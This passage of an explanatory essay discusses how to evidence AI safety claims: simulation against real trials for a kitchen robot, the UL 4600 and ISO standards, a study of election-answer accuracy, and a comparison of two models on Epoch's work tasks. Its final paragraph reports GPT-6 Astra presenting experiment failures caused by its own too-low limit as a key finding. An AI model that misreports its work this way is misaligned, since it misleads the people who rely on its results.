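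But tasks in the same home share a floor, a set of lamps and a cutlery drawer. If the simulator's errors within a home have a correlation of 0.2, the 400 tasks provide as much information as only 222 independent ones. The margin grows to 2.1 points and the gap could exceed four, so the developer can no longer make the claim. Running two tasks in each of 200 homes would reduce the margin to about 1.7 points with the same number of rollouts.

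Step 2 needs separate evidence, such as a survey of what customers own and what they ask the robot to do. If the developer recruited the 80 homes from its own employees, both steps may be wrong in the same direction, because employees may have tidier kitchens or know which requests confuse the robot.

A new policy, a different camera or a move into a country with different kitchens would void this case until the developer rechecked the affected steps. Evidence that people were putting adversarial patterns in front of the robot would also void it, because none of the 400 tasks included one. The developer can also decide in advance how many drops in the field would make it withdraw the claim. If the true failure rate is the estimated 3%, the first 1,000 tasks should produce about 30 drops, and the developer might set the limit at 42. Assuming the tasks are independent, a robot with a 3% failure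 rate would reach that limit by chance about 2% of the time, and one with a 5% failure rate would reach it about 90% of the time.

Even if this claim were well supported, that would not show that the robot is safe around children. The claim counts a dropped spoon the same as a dropped knife, and 12 drops provide little evidence about injuries.

### What the standards require

UL 4600 applies to vehicles, but its approach would also suit a household robot, with the same main limitation. In the standard, "safe" means having an acceptable risk as the safety case defines it, so the developer who writes the case also decides what is acceptable. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* points out how much latitude this gives developers. UL's *Intent and key principles* confirms that the standard sets no pass-or-fail criteria and no acceptable level of risk.

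UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, who mostly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, whose writer contributed much of the standard, the assessor can work for the same company as the developer. The assessment report states how far the developer has met the requirements but does not disclose the safety case. A statement that a product conforms to UL 4600 therefore gives a buyer some assurance about the structure of the safety argument, but does not show whether the developer aimed for one injury in a million hours or one in a thousand.

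The standard requires less evidence about perception than the closed-loop studies suggest is necessary. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) examined the 2019 public draft, which required a developer claiming acceptable perception to report at least the rates of missed and falsely reported objects. The draft allowed "other relevant metrics" but did not prescribe any tests. Those rates don't show when misses happen or how long they last, so a developer could meet the minimum and still have no evidence about whether the car stops.

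Other parts of the standards address that gap. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on AI in road vehicles, both emphasise how a model's errors lead to failures of the whole system. Both also emphasise identifying which inputs matter for safety. For a stop sign, these would include views from just before the car has to brake.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from a system's limitations rather than from faults, such as when a working camera is blinded by the sun. According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083*, this standard is insufficient for highly automated driving, even alongside ISO 26262, the older standard for faults in car electronics. The paper recommends adding UL 4600 for the safety argument and ISO 5083 for design and testing. A robot arm that mistakes a cat for a cushion would have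 the type of problem ISO 21448 covers. Arguably, so would an arm fooled by a sticker, since every part of the robot works as built.

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) gives three conditions for using simulation as evidence: the developer can justify the simulator's fidelity, the scenarios cover enough of the possible situations, and at least some real tests validate the results. In the kitchen example, the first and third conditions concern step 3, and the second concerns step 2. Ten paired rollouts would satisfy the third condition but leave the gap between simulation and reality almost unknown. CEN's draft European railway standard, *Railway applications*, similarly sets out how an organisation can establish that a simulation is credible enough to replace or supplement physical tests. Trains run on fixed tracks and follow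 well-understood mechanics, so an organisation can establish the credibility of a railway simulator more easily than that of a kitchen simulator.

### Is real testing too much to ask?

A developer could object that demanding real trials does more harm than good. Real trials are slow, and a company that updates its policy every month would never finish testing one version before replacing it. Some are too dangerous to run, such as testing on a person whether a patch makes a robot swing a pan at someone. Delay also leads to injuries. At the rates Waymo reports, people driving 10 million miles would have about 31 more injury crashes than its cars would over the same distance, and a regulator who held such a car back for another year of testing would be responsible for some of those crashes.

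The last point is the most serious, but it depends on knowing that the system is safer, and Waymo's evidence for that comes from driving on real roads. Before Waymo had driven on those roads, a safety advantage of the same size in simulation would have been a prediction. Robot developers mostly still have only predictions of this kind. The benefit of releasing a kitchen robot early is also smaller, because washing dishes is much less dangerous than driving.

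A better answer to the objection about speed is to use a few matched real trials to correct many simulated ones. The 400 tasks in the kitchen example would take about 33 hours at five minutes each, plus travel between the homes. That would be a significant expense, but a company about to sell thousands of robots could afford it. Monthly updates make this harder because the simulator's error partly depends on the policy, so the developer can't simply reuse last month's correction. The developer could, however, use a smaller set of new matched trials to check whether the correction still roughly holds.

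Developers can make a physical test less dangerous by replacing the person with a dummy, the boiling water with cold water and the knife with a blunt copy. Each substitution adds an assumption to the safety case, such as that the policy responds to a dummy as it would to a person. Developers can test some of these assumptions safely, for example by comparing how the policy responds to a dummy and to a person behind a protective screen.

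Matched trials help much less with the fourth claim, because an injury that occurs once in a million tasks will almost certainly not appear in 400 pairs. The objection is therefore right that real testing before release can't establish very low injury rates, but this doesn't mean that simulation can. The developer can rely on physical limits, release a few robots at first, and make a weaker claim until the record is long enough to support the stronger one.

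### Chatbots and language models

A chatbot has no camera, so a tester can send it exactly the words a user would type. This avoids the gap that image tests face between a digital file and a printed object. But the software around the model, the mix of questions and the definition of failure can still differ between the test and ordinary use.

All three differences matter in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026), a study of how seven AI products answered election questions before the November 2026 US midterms. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Anthropic's Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

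In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers*, published that November, Anthropic told NPR that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. Companies use this interface to build Claude into their own products, while the public mostly uses Claude.ai. According to Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude.ai adds safeguards including standing instructions on political neutrality and a banner that directs people with voting questions to a nonpartisan source. Claude can also search the web when search is on, and two earlier models did so for 92% and 95% of election questions in Anthropic's tests.

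These safeguards would affect the results in different ways. A web search can correct an outdated deadline, so a test without web search could overstate the error rate on Claude.ai. The banner doesn't change the answer, but it might stop a user from acting on a wrong one, much as a tracker can keep a system from missing a sign that its detector fails to see in one frame. The instructions on neutrality would probably have little effect on an answer about polling hours.

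The nonprofit behind the study, Innovating for the Public Good, told NPR that it got comparable results on the web interface. If so, the missing safeguards probably don't explain most of the wrong answers. But an error rate doesn't measure whether the banner protected people. Gardner reports a measure closer to harm, finding that 5.9% of the voting answers across all products could have led someone to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a step. The results from the developer interface are the relevant ones for a company that builds a voting guide on it without adding search or a banner.

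The mix of questions also limits what the study can support. The researchers took their wording from popular Google searches and covered 63 close races for Congress and governor, but no low-profile contests such as judicial races and ballot measures. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that most people asked Claude for information, but that they were much more likely to want help deciding in low-profile contests. Claude may make more mistakes there because it has less news coverage to draw on. If so, the study would understate the danger for the voters who rely on Claude most.

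Anthropic's own tests from April supported a separate claim, that its models refuse harmful election requests and help with legitimate ones. The models did so on at least 99.8% of 600 election prompts, but a model can pass that test and still give the wrong registration deadline.

The second case concerns the ranking of two models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In November 2026 they roughly tied on an index of model capabilities that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then compared them on tasks from Epoch's own work, which people graded by the standard they apply to employees. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%.

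An index can hide differences because it is an average. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that when the previous versions scored 166 and 164, GPT-6 Astra was ahead in mathematics but behind in software engineering, by 164 to 167. An employer who needs software would want the software engineering comparison. Yet the two previous versions both scored 65% on Epoch's tasks in October, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. The index was therefore a good guide to how those versions compared at work in October, but a poor guide to how their successors compared a month later.

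Epoch's October round had 11 tasks, all from one organisation (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), so the 17-point gap could be different at a law firm. Epoch had also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it, and leaving out solved tasks lowers the average.

The 17-point gap is good evidence that Fable 5.2 is the better choice for work like Epoch's, but neither model met the employee standard on any task. The score is the share of requirements a model meets, and one missed requirement can ruin the rest of the work. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Before leaving either model unsupervised, an employer would need evidence that it completes whole tasks acceptably, which the gap does not provide.
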